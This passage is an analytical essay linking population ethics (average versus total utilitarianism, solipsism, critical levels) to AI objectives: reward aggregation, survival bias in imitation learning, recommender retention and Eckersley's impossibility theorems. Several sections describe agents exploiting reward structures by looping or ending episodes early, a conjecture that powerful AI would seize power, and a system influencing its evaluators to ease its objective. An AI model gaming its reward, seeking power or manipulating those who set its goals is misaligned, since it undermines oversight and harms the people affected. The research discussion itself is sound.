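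*Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* uses a population of 10¹⁸, a conservative estimate of how many mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out. An averagist called Ava can take one unit of welfare for herself or give a thousand others a thousand units each. Giving is almost certain to do a million times more good, but if Ava's credence in solipsism is one in a billion, taking the unit has about a thousand times the expected value. At that credence, her own interests count a billion times as much as anyone else's. She should be selfish as long as her credence is above about one in a trillion.

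The argument depends on solipsism not being absurdly improbable. Tarsney thinks we should have at least a 10 per cent credence that our ordinary view of the world is fundamentally wrong, because philosophers agree so little about metaphysics. He thinks at least a tenth of that should go to alternatives someone has already thought of. Solipsism is one of these, and he doubts that others are vastly more probable or that thousands of others are equally plausible. He arrives at a credence in solipsism between one in a hundred and one in a billion. He also asked people on social media for their credence, and the median of the precise answers was one in a hundred, though the survey had only 32 respondents and he calls it extremely unscientific.

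These numbers are guesses, but the problem also arises without solipsism. Suppose an averagist has a 1 per cent credence that only 10²⁰ beings will ever exist and a 99 per cent credence that 10⁵⁰ will. The same benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller population, or about 10²⁸ times as much after weighting by the probabilities. She should therefore base her choices almost entirely on the possibility that the population is the smaller one, unless she could do correspondingly more good in the larger one.

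### Attempts to avoid the solipsism problem

Ignoring very small probabilities would deal with solipsism at a credence of one in a billion, but not with a 1 per cent chance of a small population. The policy also has well-known problems, so Tarsney does not rely on it.

Other ways of averaging may reduce the problem. If we average welfare at each moment and then add up the moments, N is the number of beings alive now instead of the number who ever live. With 10¹¹ mammals and a credence of one in a billion, a person's own welfare would count about a hundred times as much as another's. Averaging over present and future lives also makes N smaller, because it leaves out past lives. Averaging within each life and then adding the lives removes the problem, because the number of lives no longer affects anyone's weight. But this version can count further happy years as a loss, as in Hurka's example.

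Variable-value theories help when populations are small enough. Tarsney considers one that multiplies the average by N/(N + 1 billion) for a population of N. A population of one gets a multiplier of about a billionth, which is small enough to make Ava's altruistic option better. But if there are 10²² beings, her own interests still count about ten thousand times as much as anyone else's. Rank-discounted utilitarianism, which gives each person less weight the more people are worse off than she is, can favor Ava's own interests far more than average utilitarianism does. If Ava is alone, she is the worst-off person and gets nearly full weight. In a world full of other beings, at least a billion would probably be worse off than the people she could help, so those people would count for almost nothing.

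Thomas suggested a rule that divides expected total welfare by expected population size. When a choice does not affect how many people exist, this ranks options by expected total welfare, so solipsism has no special influence. When the choice does affect population size, the rule can violate statewise dominance by averagist standards. Suppose there are two equally likely states. The first option gives one person at 10 in one state and nine people at 20 in the other, while the second gives nine people at 11 and one person at 21, respectively. The second option has the higher average in both states, but Thomas's rule values the first at (10 + 180)/10 = 19 and the second at (99 + 21)/10 = 12.

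Tarsney concludes that averagists must either find a better theory of choice under risk, give up their view, or accept a strange kind of egoism in which acting selfishly is the best way to improve the world.

Another possible reply is that Ava should adjust her credences using the self-indication assumption, which says that a person should treat her own existence as evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist, in proportion to their number. If the only alternative to solipsism is a world with a trillion observers, this multiplies the odds against solipsism by a trillion. A prior credence in solipsism of one in a billion falls to about 10⁻²¹, and her own welfare then counts only about a billionth more than anyone else's. The assumption multiplies a large population's probability by its size, and averaging divides each benefit by the same number, so the two effects cancel. An averagist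 who accepts the assumption therefore acts like a total utilitarian with the original credences, as long as her choice does not change how many people exist.

The cancellation is exact only if the same beings count as observers and as members of the average. If 10¹¹ humans are the only observers but the average includes 5 × 10²² vertebrates, a person's credence in solipsism falls to 10⁻²⁰, and her own welfare still counts about 500 times as much as another individual's. The reply also works only if one in a billion was her credence before she took her own existence into account. If it is her credence after weighing everything, it already reflects her existence and should not be adjusted for it again.

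The self-indication assumption also has a drawback. If two theories of physics fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers, a person who accepts the assumption should be almost certain of the theory with more observers without doing an experiment. But some alternatives make the original problem worse. *Noonday Argument* argues that penalising a hypothesis in proportion to the number of distinguishable observers it implies leads to solipsism. With a trillion observers, the penalty would turn odds of a billion to one against solipsism into odds of a thousand to one in its favour. Even a total utilitarian would then have reason to put herself first, because she would think other people probably did not exist.

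## Reward per time step in artificial agents

Designers of artificial agents also have to choose between adding and averaging, but over time steps instead of people. In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings at each time step, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. Training changes the agent's rule for choosing actions, called its policy, to increase the return, which combines the rewards from all the steps into a single number.

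### Three kinds of return

If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, there are three common ways to combine them.

- The **plain sum**, r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ, suits a task that ends after n steps.
- The **discounted sum**, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, multiplies each reward by a further factor γ, the discount factor, for every step of delay. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum is finite even when the task never ends.
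- The **long-run average** is the limit of (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ)/n as n grows.

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out that the discount factor is part of the objective. Changing it can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy earns 30 at the first step and 1 at every later step, while another earns 2 at every step.

| | 30 once, then 1 per step | 2 per step |
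|---|---|---|
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 39 | 20 |
| Discounted sum, γ = 0.99 | 129 | 200 |
| Long-run average | 1 | 2 |

The second policy has the larger discounted sum whenever γ is above about 0.966. Its plain sum moves ahead at the 30th step, by 60 to 59, and stays ahead. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) prove in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if one policy has a higher long-run average than another, its running total eventually becomes larger and remains so. Totals and averages rank populations of equal size the same way for the same reason, since at any moment both policies have taken the same number of steps. The long-run average ignores any finite run of rewards, however. If both policies earned 1 per step after the first step, the initial 30 would keep one running total ahead forever without affecting either long-run average.

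The long-run average is useful for tasks that repeatedly pass through the same states, according to *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs* (2026). R-learning, an early algorithm for this objective, measures each reward by how far it exceeds the policy's current average. In population ethics terms, the average serves as a critical level for time steps. The theory of average reward is less developed than that of discounted reward. *Bridging the Gap Between Average and Discounted TD Learning* (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the equations for estimating a policy's value. Each round of updates is guaranteed to shrink the error in the estimates with discounting, but not with average reward.

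### Which preferences a sum of rewards can represent

The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the "reward hypothesis", that we can think of all goals as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that this doesn't work for some tasks if the reward is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the agent's most recent experience. Bowling and colleagues then worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent, given certain assumptions about what the hypothesis means.

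They start from preferences over histories, which are finite sequences of observations and actions, and over lotteries between histories. Four of their conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, namely completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. These guarantee a utility function u over whole histories. The fifth, temporal γ-indifference, concerns what happens when the same step t is placed before two different histories. It requires the step to multiply the difference in value between them by a factor γ(t), which depends only on the step. The five conditions hold if and only if there is a Markov reward r such that

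u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

for every step t and history h, with the empty history worth 0. If γ(t) is always 1, this is a plain sum. A constant γ(t) below 1 gives a discounted sum.

Bowling and colleagues do not discuss populations, but the fifth condition is much like separability, applied to steps instead of people. Under this condition, a step that two histories share cannot reverse their order. The average over a finite history violates it, just as the life average violates separability, because a shared step with a low reward can reverse the order.

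Preferences that satisfy only the first four axioms can still be represented by rewards that depend on the whole history. The reward for a step is the amount by which it changes u. If u is the average so far, a step worth w that follows N steps with average L gets a reward of (w − L)/(N + 1), which is also the formula for the effect of one added life on the life average. An agent could calculate this reward from its current state if the state included N and L.

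Some views in population ethics violate the earlier axioms too. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) observes that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that cannot be compared. A single reward therefore cannot express critical-range utilitarianism, which leaves some outcomes unranked. Continuity excludes rankings that give one good absolute priority over another. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) develops axioms for agents that have such priorities and use several rewards in order of importance.

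Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, stress that Bowling and colleagues' result depends on how one interprets the hypothesis. For example, Bowling and colleagues count one policy as better than another if the histories it produces are eventually always preferred, which Abel and Ho regard as a natural choice but not the only one. They also point to 2025 work by Ávila Pires and colleagues on agents that track a running total, which allows goals such as keeping the total within a certain range.

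### Net happiness as the reward

The reward at each step could be everyone's net happiness at that step, as one participant suggested in the LessWrong discussion of the sliding-window proposal. Maximizing the plain sum of these rewards is total utilitarianism, provided that lifetime welfare is the sum of momentary welfare. With a discount factor of 0.99 per year, happiness a century from now would count for about 37 per cent as much as happiness today. The long-run average reward divides by the number of steps, not the number of people, so maximizing it is not average utilitarianism. Having twice as many equally happy people at every step would double the long-run average.

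The commenter who proposed windows avoided the word "reward" because it usually implies that the agent can observe the reward. Bowling and colleagues show that the agent need not observe it, since their theorem also covers rewards supplied by a designer who sees more than the agent does. Net happiness can therefore define what the agent should maximise, but training would have to use an estimate because no designer can observe everyone's happiness.

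The commenter also objected that relativity gives no unique way to divide the world into successive states. This objection, too, matters more for a discounted sum than for a plain one. The commenter admitted that the point was pedantic for most models of agents, but would object to a proof about all rational agents that relied on such states.

A more practical limitation is that a reward for present happiness ignores how long each person lives. Broome's long-lived and short-lived populations both produce the reward sequence 2, 2, 2, 2, so every method of combining rewards treats them as equally good. To favour longer lives, a designer would have to record extra information in the state, such as births, so that the reward could subtract a critical level when each new life begins.

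How much the state must record depends on the objective. Suppose the aim is to maximise the sum of the square roots of people's lifetime welfare. Seven units of welfare for someone who has already had 9 should give a reward of √16 − √9 = 1, while the same amount for a newborn should give √7, or about 2.65. The state must therefore include how much welfare each living person has had so far, but it can leave out the dead, whose contributions no longer change. If the aim is to maximise the life average, the state must include the number of people who have ever lived, including the ancient Egyptians, and their total welfare.

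*History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (Haskell, 2026) gives a general method for finding the smallest memory that such preferences require, in a model of one decision-maker's consumption over a finite time. Two histories can share a memory if they end in the same physical state, are equally good when followed by any common plan, and remain equivalent after any common next step. Under further conditions, an agent that knows only the physical state and this memory can choose as well as one that remembers the whole history.

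### Episodes that can end early

So far the choice of zero has not mattered, because the policies compared have all taken the same number of steps. In many tasks, however, the agent can shorten or prolong an episode. Suppose an episode can last two steps or ten, with a reward of −1 at every step, and a designer then adds 2 to each reward.

| | Ends after 2 steps | Lasts 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Sum at −1 per step | −2 | −10 |
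| Sum at 1 per step | 2 | 10 |
| Average at −1 per step | −1 | −1 |
| Average at 1 per step | 1 | 1 |

An agent that maximises the sum of rewards ends the episode early if each step gives −1 and prolongs it if each step gives 1. An agent that maximises the average per step is indifferent to the episode's length in both cases. Adding k to every reward adds kn to the sum over n steps but only k to the average. Similarly, shifting the zero of lifetime welfare can change which population has the higher total but not which has the higher average. Discounting does not remove the sum's dependence on length. With γ = 0.99, adding 2 per step increases the return by about 4 for the short episode and 19 for the long one.

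Maximising the average has a different fault. An agent that maximises average reward will end an episode early if the remaining rewards are positive but below the average so far. Hurka's example of a person whose further happy years count as a loss illustrates the same problem.

Researchers often treat an episode that has ended as if it continued forever in an absorbing state, where every action leads back to the same state and the reward is 0. If the designer also adds 2 to each step in the absorbing state, the short episode is worth 18 over ten steps and the long one 10, so the agent still prefers to end early. A summing agent's choice therefore depends on how the reward at each step compares with the reward per step in the absorbing state.

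### Survival bias in imitation learning

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) identifies this problem in adversarial imitation learning, which trains an agent to copy an expert. A second model, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. It gives each action a score D between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that look more like the expert's. The agent's reward is calculated from D.

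One common formula, −log(1 − D), never gives a negative reward. Since finishing is worth 0, the agent can gain by delaying the end of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert moves from the first state to the second and then to the goal. Another policy goes from the first state to the second, back to the first, to the second again and then to the goal.

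The first move makes up half the steps of both policies, so a fully trained discriminator gives it a score of 1/2. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, so its score is 2/3. The expert never moves back, so that move scores 0. With logarithms to base 10, the rewards are about 0.30, 0.48 and 0. At γ = 0.99, the expert's path has a return of about 0.77 and the loop about 1.06, so the agent learns to loop even though the discriminator correctly gives the wrong move a score of 0.

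Another common formula, log(D), gives only negative rewards or zero, so an agent may end the episode early to avoid further penalties. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) calls the two problems "survival bias" and "termination bias", and traces both to the implicit reward of 0 after an episode ends. A third formula can give rewards of either sign, but Kostrikov and colleagues found that agents trained with it also tend to end episodes early. At the start of training, the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative.

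Kostrikov and colleagues trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose task rewards it for staying upright. They used a discriminator that gave every action a score of 0.5, so the agent received the same positive reward at every step and no information about the expert. It still reached about a third of the expert's performance and did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly. Good results on such a task are therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned from the expert.

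On tasks where a simulated robot arm had to reach or push a block quickly, the same formula failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues solved this by training the discriminator to learn a reward for the absorbing state too. If experts finish quickly, the agent then earns a positive reward for having finished. The 2020 paper objects that this can fail when an episode can end in several ways, only some of which complete the task.

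The reward for the absorbing state, like Broome's neutral level for continuing to live, determines whether another period adds value or takes it away. Kostrikov and colleagues do not connect their work with population ethics.

### Objectives with different discount factors

An agent may also have to serve several objectives or people. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) shows that adding up their values can make the agent's plans inconsistent over time if they discount the future at different rates. In the paper's example, an agent chooses each day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 a day with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day with a discount factor of 0.9.

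| Plan | Combined value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same values, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

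Pitis proves that no way of combining arbitrary objectives avoids this kind of problem while meeting a few conditions. The combined preferences must satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and they must be indifferent between options that are equally good on every objective. Today's preferences about tomorrow's choices must also match tomorrow's preferences. By Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, the first two conditions require a weighted sum with fixed weights. But after one day, the remaining value of play is multiplied by 0.5 and that of work by 0.9, so today's plan requires relative weights of 0.5 and 0.9 tomorrow. Fixed weights can match these only if the discount factors are equal.

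The solution is to let the weights depend on history. If the weights on the second day are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work, working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, while playing once more first is worth 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan. Pitis shows that adding one number per objective to the state is enough to keep track of these weights.

Pitis compares successive steps to generations. If every later step must follow the first step's plan, the first generation controls the whole future. Averaging over all steps treats the generations equally and favours working every day, but Pitis objects that playing once at the start would benefit the first generation and harm nobody. As a compromise, he proposes letting the influence of past preferences fade. In a version where the agent gradually comes to value occasional play, under one such rule it plays once, works for 23 steps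 and then plays every tenth step. By the first generation's standards, this plan is worth 3.163, close to the maximum of 3.2.

The impossibility disappears if all the objectives have the same discount factor, as they would for a total utilitarian who gives equal weight to welfare at every time. Pitis leaves open whether there is a correct discount factor for everyone, and notes that applying one would mean replacing people's expressed time preferences with idealised ones.

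## AI objectives when the system can change who is counted

A service can change its score by changing who uses it. Suppose a company rates a recommender system by its users' average satisfaction, and ninety users are at 8 while ten are at 2.

| | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|
| All hundred stay as they are | 740 | 7.4 |
| The ten leave | 720 | 8.0 |
| The ten stay and rise to 8 | 800 | 8.0 |

The average is the same whether the company loses the ten users or satisfies them. The total differs between these outcomes, but it counts the departure as a loss even if the ten find a better service elsewhere. To measure the effect on people's welfare, the company would have to keep all hundred in the calculation and find out how the ten fared after leaving. If they had 0 afterwards, the average over the original hundred would be 7.2, and if they had 5, it would be 7.7.

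Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, observes that average utilitarianism is an implicit value in almost every experiment on search engines and recommender systems. Researchers run the competing systems on the same sample of queries or users, so ranking them by average or by total gives the same order. Diaz proposes that researchers also compare systems by their worst results. Comparing only the single worst result left 83 per cent of the entries in one 2021 search competition tied, so he compares the next-worst results when the worst are equal. None of these comparisons can show whether badly served people will stop using the system, because the sample is fixed.

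### Groups that drop out

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, show how a system can lose a group of users although nobody intends it. In their model, developers repeatedly train a system to minimise its average loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, on data from current users. After each round, some users leave and others arrive. A group with λ users and average loss R has

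λν(R) + b

users in the next round, where ν(R) is the fraction who stay, which falls as the loss rises, and b is the number of newcomers.

In one example, a system has to give all its users the same number, although one group wants −1 and the other wants 1. Each user's loss is the squared distance between the number given and the number she wants, so the average loss is smallest when the system gives the mean of the numbers its users want.

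| Share of users who want −1 | Number given | Loss for those who want −1 | Loss for those who want 1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 0.64 | 1.44 | 0.96 |
| 90% | −0.8 | 0.04 | 3.24 | 0.36 |

If the fraction of users who stay is e^(−R), the even split is unstable. A chance difference in group size grows until the system gives one group exactly what it wants. The average loss falls as this happens, because a shrinking share of users is badly served.

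Minimising total loss instead of average loss would not prevent this, because the number of users is fixed within each round and so both objectives select the same model. They can select different models only if the system considers how its choices affect who will use it later. Minimising total loss would then be even worse, since the total falls to zero when everyone leaves.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose distributionally robust optimisation, a remedy that does not require developers to know which group anyone belongs to. It trains the model for the worst reweighting of the data, within a limit set by the size of the smallest group the developers want to protect. In practice, training ignores losses below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 1, losses of 0.5, 2 and 3 count as 0, 1 and 4.

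In a simulation with two groups of equal size, ordinary training served both well at first, but in most runs one group's accuracy fell sharply after about 300 rounds. With robust training, it stayed at about 80 per cent. The researchers also built ten autocomplete systems from tweets in African-American English and Standard American English, one for each combination of five dialect mixtures and the two training methods. They asked 1,000 online workers to retype tweets using one of the systems, rate their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and say whether they would keep using it. From the answers, they estimated that robust training would raise median satisfaction for the minority dialect from 3.7 to 4.0, and retention from 0.7 to 0.85, with slightly worse results for the majority. But they simulated departures from the survey answers rather than observing real ones. They also assigned the dialects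 to the workers, who may not have spoken them.

The robust score still covers only the people who remain, so it improves if the ten dissatisfied users in the opening example leave, just as the average does. The remedy works by giving poorly served users less reason to leave, so it does not protect against a system that could plan ahead and drive them away.

### Retention as the objective

*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender with two groups of users, who visit more often when it identifies their tastes correctly and less often when it does not. The recommender learns quickly and the users change their habits slowly. If the groups are hard to tell apart and the popular group's share of users is above a threshold, the recommender increasingly favours that group and the niche group drifts away. In the standard simulation the threshold is 35 per cent,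 so the niche users leave when the groups are equal in size, but both groups stay when three quarters of the users are niche. In another simulation the threshold starts at 53 per cent and drops below 50, so two equal groups both visit more often at first, until the trend reverses and the niche users leave.

Shashidhar and colleagues also examined about 410 million interactions on a commercial music platform. About half of the users who listened mainly to niche music stopped using the platform for at least thirty days, compared with a quarter of those who listened mainly to popular music. This fits the model, but the two kinds of listener may differ in other ways that affect how long they stay.

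Maximising a total can also drive people away. *Beyond Match Maximization and Fairness* (Kishimoto, Takehi et al., 2026) studies dating platforms that try to produce as many matches as possible. The algorithm keeps recommending the most popular people, and users with few matches leave. In data from a large platform, the first few matches do the most to keep a user there. The paper's method therefore estimates how each user's chance of staying depends on their number of matches so far. It then recommends the people for whom a match would raise this chance most, counting the effect on both people in the match. In tests on simulated data and data from a Japanese dating platform, this kept more users than maximising matches or equalising exposure.

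An algorithm that maximises retention in effect gives each remaining user a score of 1, however well she fares. This objective rewards it for serving users who might leave, but not for improving the lives of users who would stay anyway. On a dating platform, a user who leaves because she has found a partner also counts as a loss.

*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) treats competition between groups like a problem in ecology and concludes that social groups affected by machine learning need deliberate conservation to survive, although its model assumes that nobody belongs to more than one group. A system can also stop observing people who have not chosen to leave. A lender, for example, learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows that when a model determines whose outcomes its developers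 observe, retraining on those outcomes alone can mislead the developers and undermine the usual guarantees that repeated training will settle on a stable model.

### Filling the world with the best pattern

A much more powerful AI system might be able to choose a whole population, not just gain or lose a few users. If its objective is a sum of scores for separate regions, and the same things are possible in every region, it can maximise the sum by filling every region with copies of the highest-scoring pattern. Some people concerned with AI safety see this as a serious obstacle to giving such a system an additive objective, since almost everyone would consider endless copies a poor use of the future.

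Limited resources affect what the system repeats, but they do not stop the repetition. Suppose there are 1,000 units of resources, and a mind that uses r units has welfare √(r − 1). A mind then needs one unit to exist, and each further unit adds less welfare than the one before.

| Units per mind | Minds | Welfare of each | Total | Average | Critical-level value, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
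| 2 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 250 |
| 5 | 200 | 2 | 400 | 2 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 3 | 300 | 3 | 250 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.6 | 31.1 |

Total welfare is greatest with two units per mind, because the welfare produced per unit, √(r − 1)/r, peaks at r = 2. Giving everything to one mind is wasteful because returns diminish, and so is creating minds that are too small, because each mind uses one unit just to exist. A critical level of 0.5 favours fewer, larger minds, but they are still all alike. If some regions have more energy or material than others, the best pattern may differ between them, in which case the system would repeat several patterns instead of one.

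Average welfare is highest when a single mind has all the resources, if nobody else counts. But if 10,000 other people exist at welfare 0 whatever the system does, the averages are 0.048, 0.039, 0.030 and 0.003, which ranks the options in the same order as the totals. A system that maximised average welfare in a world with a large enough background population would therefore also fill its regions with copies.

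A value placed on variety helps only if it applies to the world as a whole. If each region scores higher for its own internal variety, the system makes copies of the best varied region. Suppose instead that lives are counted across the whole world, and that n lives are worth 3√n, 2√n or 1√n, depending on which of three kinds they are. With room for 1,400 lives, the best mixture has 900 of the first kind, 400 of the second and 100 of the third. This mixture is worth 90 + 40 + 10 = 140, compared with about 112 for 1,400 lives of the first kind.

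The system still makes hundreds of copies because this example has only three kinds of life. With millions of kinds of nearly equal value, it might make few copies or none, so a designer would have to decide how different two lives must be to count as different kinds. The objective is also no longer separable between people. The first life of the best kind adds 3 to the value of the world and the nine-hundredth adds about 0.05, though both lives may be equally good for the people living them. Distant people who lived similar lives could therefore reduce the value that a new life adds, much as the ancient Egyptians can under average utilitarianism.

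The best pattern can be large and complex. If a region is large enough to hold a whole civilisation, its score can reflect friendship, culture and history, and the system would repeat civilisations instead of minds. Whether that would be bad depends on whether an identical second civilisation is worth less than the first. A total utilitarian would say it is not.

### What a sum over the physical world would have to specify

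To maximise a sum of welfare, a system would also have to identify which parts of the world have welfare, and how much. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (Oesterheld, 2015) works out such a sum for a cellular automaton, a simple model of physics in which each cell of a grid has one of a few states and a fixed rule updates the whole grid at each time step. The model has no ready-made agents, so Oesterheld considers every finite arrangement of cells at every time step. He calls each arrangement a structure and asks what preferences it would have if it had any.

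He treats each possible utility function u as a hypothesis about a structure's purpose, and estimates its probability with Bayes' theorem:

P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) P(u) / P(structure).

Here P(u) is how plausible the goal is in itself, and P(structure | u) is the probability that someone pursuing that goal would have chosen this structure. Suppose two goals are equally plausible, but the structure is three times as likely to be chosen for the first as for the second. Given the structure, their probabilities are 0.75 and 0.25. If the history of the world satisfies the first goal to degree 0.8 and the second to degree 0.4, the structure's welfare is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7. The value of the history is the sum of welfare over all structures and time steps.

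Several parts of the formula remain open:

- P(u) requires a view about which goals are plausible. Oesterheld suggests giving simpler goals a higher probability, but the standard way of doing this is impossible to compute.
- P(structure | u) requires a theory of rational choice, which philosophers still dispute.
- Adding different agents' utilities requires a common scale, since doubling an agent's utility function doubles its influence on the sum.
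- If the sum has infinitely many terms, its value can depend on the order in which they are added.

Oesterheld expects only constant utility functions to get a high probability for a meaningless structure, such as a random patch of cells. These functions value every history equally, and he regards them as irrelevant to decisions. But the constant matters if an action can turn such a structure into an agent. If the patch scores d and the agent would score 0.7, creating the agent changes the sum by 0.7 − d, so the constant acts as a critical level, as the default score does in the window proposal. Oesterheld also suggests limiting utilities to between 0 and 1. If d is 0, the new agent's own score could then never lower the sum, however badly its life went.

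Dividing the formula's sum by the number of structures would not make it average utilitarian. Every finite set of cells counts as a structure, whatever it contains, so the number of structures is the same in every history and the average would rank histories exactly as the sum does. An averagist would need to say which structures are agents, which Oesterheld's method was meant to avoid. Overlapping structures raise a similar problem. An agent, the same agent without one of its cells, and the same agent with a neighbouring cell added are three structures, so the probabilities would have to keep the sum from counting one set of preferences many times.

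If computer programs can have welfare, counting them as persons is harder than adding up their welfare over time. Suppose a program runs for ten hours at welfare 1 an hour. Someone then copies it, and both versions run for another ten hours.

| How many lives there are | Total | Life average | Slice average, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| One life with two branches | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| The original's life and the copy's | 30 | 15 | 1 |
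| One life before copying and two after | 30 | 10 | 1 |

The total and the slice average do not depend on which programs count as the same person, but the life average does, as does any critical level that applies once per life. Oesterheld's sum does not depend on this either, because it runs over structures at time steps without linking them into lives. But time-slices can also be hard to count. If a program runs at half speed, a designer must decide whether the same computation now contains twice as much welfare. If someone pauses it for a year, the slice average depends on whether that year counts as a year at zero welfare or is left out. Since Oesterheld's utility functions apply to the whole history, a stored program might keep adding to the sum while nothing is running.

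### Objectives with explicit uncertainty

Arrhenius's impossibility theorems apply to any complete ranking of populations, however precisely it defines welfare. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, concludes that AI systems making high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have an objective that ranks every pair of outcomes. He thinks the problem already arises for systems that control weapons, allocate medical care or assess defendants' risk of reoffending. Learning the objective from human feedback would not avoid the problem, because people's judgments about pairs of outcomes reflect the same conflicting principles. Many philosophers accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, but Eckersley thinks doing so for these systems would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept.

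Eckersley proposes building uncertainty into the objective, for example by letting the system treat some outcomes as incomparable. He proves that the system must then leave open at least two of the comparisons that lead to a contradiction. In Parfit's argument, these are the judgments that A+ is at least as good as A, that B is better than A+ and that A is better than B. The first two imply by transitivity that B is better than A, so suspending judgment only about A and B does not resolve the conflict. Critical-range utilitarianism can leave exactly two comparisons open, since it can treat both A+ and B as incomparable with A.

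The other method gives each comparison a probability. Any consistent ranking violates at least one of the n judgments in a cycle, so the probabilities of violating them add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/n or more. For Parfit's three populations, the system can reach this limit by giving a probability of one third to each of three rankings, listed here from worst to best:

- A, A+, B
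- A+, B, A
- B, A, A+

Each judgment then has a probability of two thirds. But if the system always chooses whichever of two options is more likely to be better, it will move from A to A+, from A+ to B and from B back to A. Eckersley suggests that a system should ask for human supervision unless one option leads by some margin. Requiring a margin greater than one third would prevent this cycle.

A rule based on these probabilities also ignores how much is at stake. It may favour an option with a 70 per cent chance of being slightly better over one with a 30 per cent chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the system takes the stakes into account by calculating expected value, it goes back to ranking every option, and the impossibility theorems apply to that ranking. Leaving outcomes incomparable avoids this. The system could then do nothing, choose at random, ask a person or look for another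 option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

He also offers two conjectures without proof. The first is that a powerful agent that is certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to take power away from others. The second is that an uncertain agent will do so only if others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second conjecture seems doubtful, because the same means can serve different objectives. An agent unsure whether to maximise total welfare or critical-level value might conclude that controlling more resources would help with both.

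Aliman and Kester (2019), in *Augmented Utilitarianism for AGI Safety*, argue that the impossibility theorems do not apply if the utility of an outcome depends on the mental states of the people who evaluate it. People who find Parfit's enormous population Z repugnant react to the prospect of their own world turning into it. People already living in a world like Z might find it equally repugnant to move to the small, happy population A, since that could require most of them to die out. In *Requisite Variety in Ethical Utility Functions for AI Value Alignment*, Aliman and Kester (2019) agree with Eckersley that objectives based on outcomes alone are a safety risk. They propose a utility function Uₓ(s, a, s′), where x is the person evaluating, s the present state, a the action and s′ the result.

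This explains why a total or average of future people's welfare may fail to match present people's judgments, but the theorems may still apply. If we fix the evaluator and the present state, and each population can be reached by only one action, the function ranks all the available populations. Arrhenius's proofs apply to any such ranking, wherever it comes from, if enough different populations are available. If the evaluator accepts all of Arrhenius's conditions, no utility function can match the evaluator's judgments.

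The proposal also makes the objective depend on whose mental states count. Aliman and Kester expect society to update the utility function regularly, much as it holds elections. A system that could influence people's attitudes before an update, or affect who takes part, might end up with an objective that is easier to satisfy.
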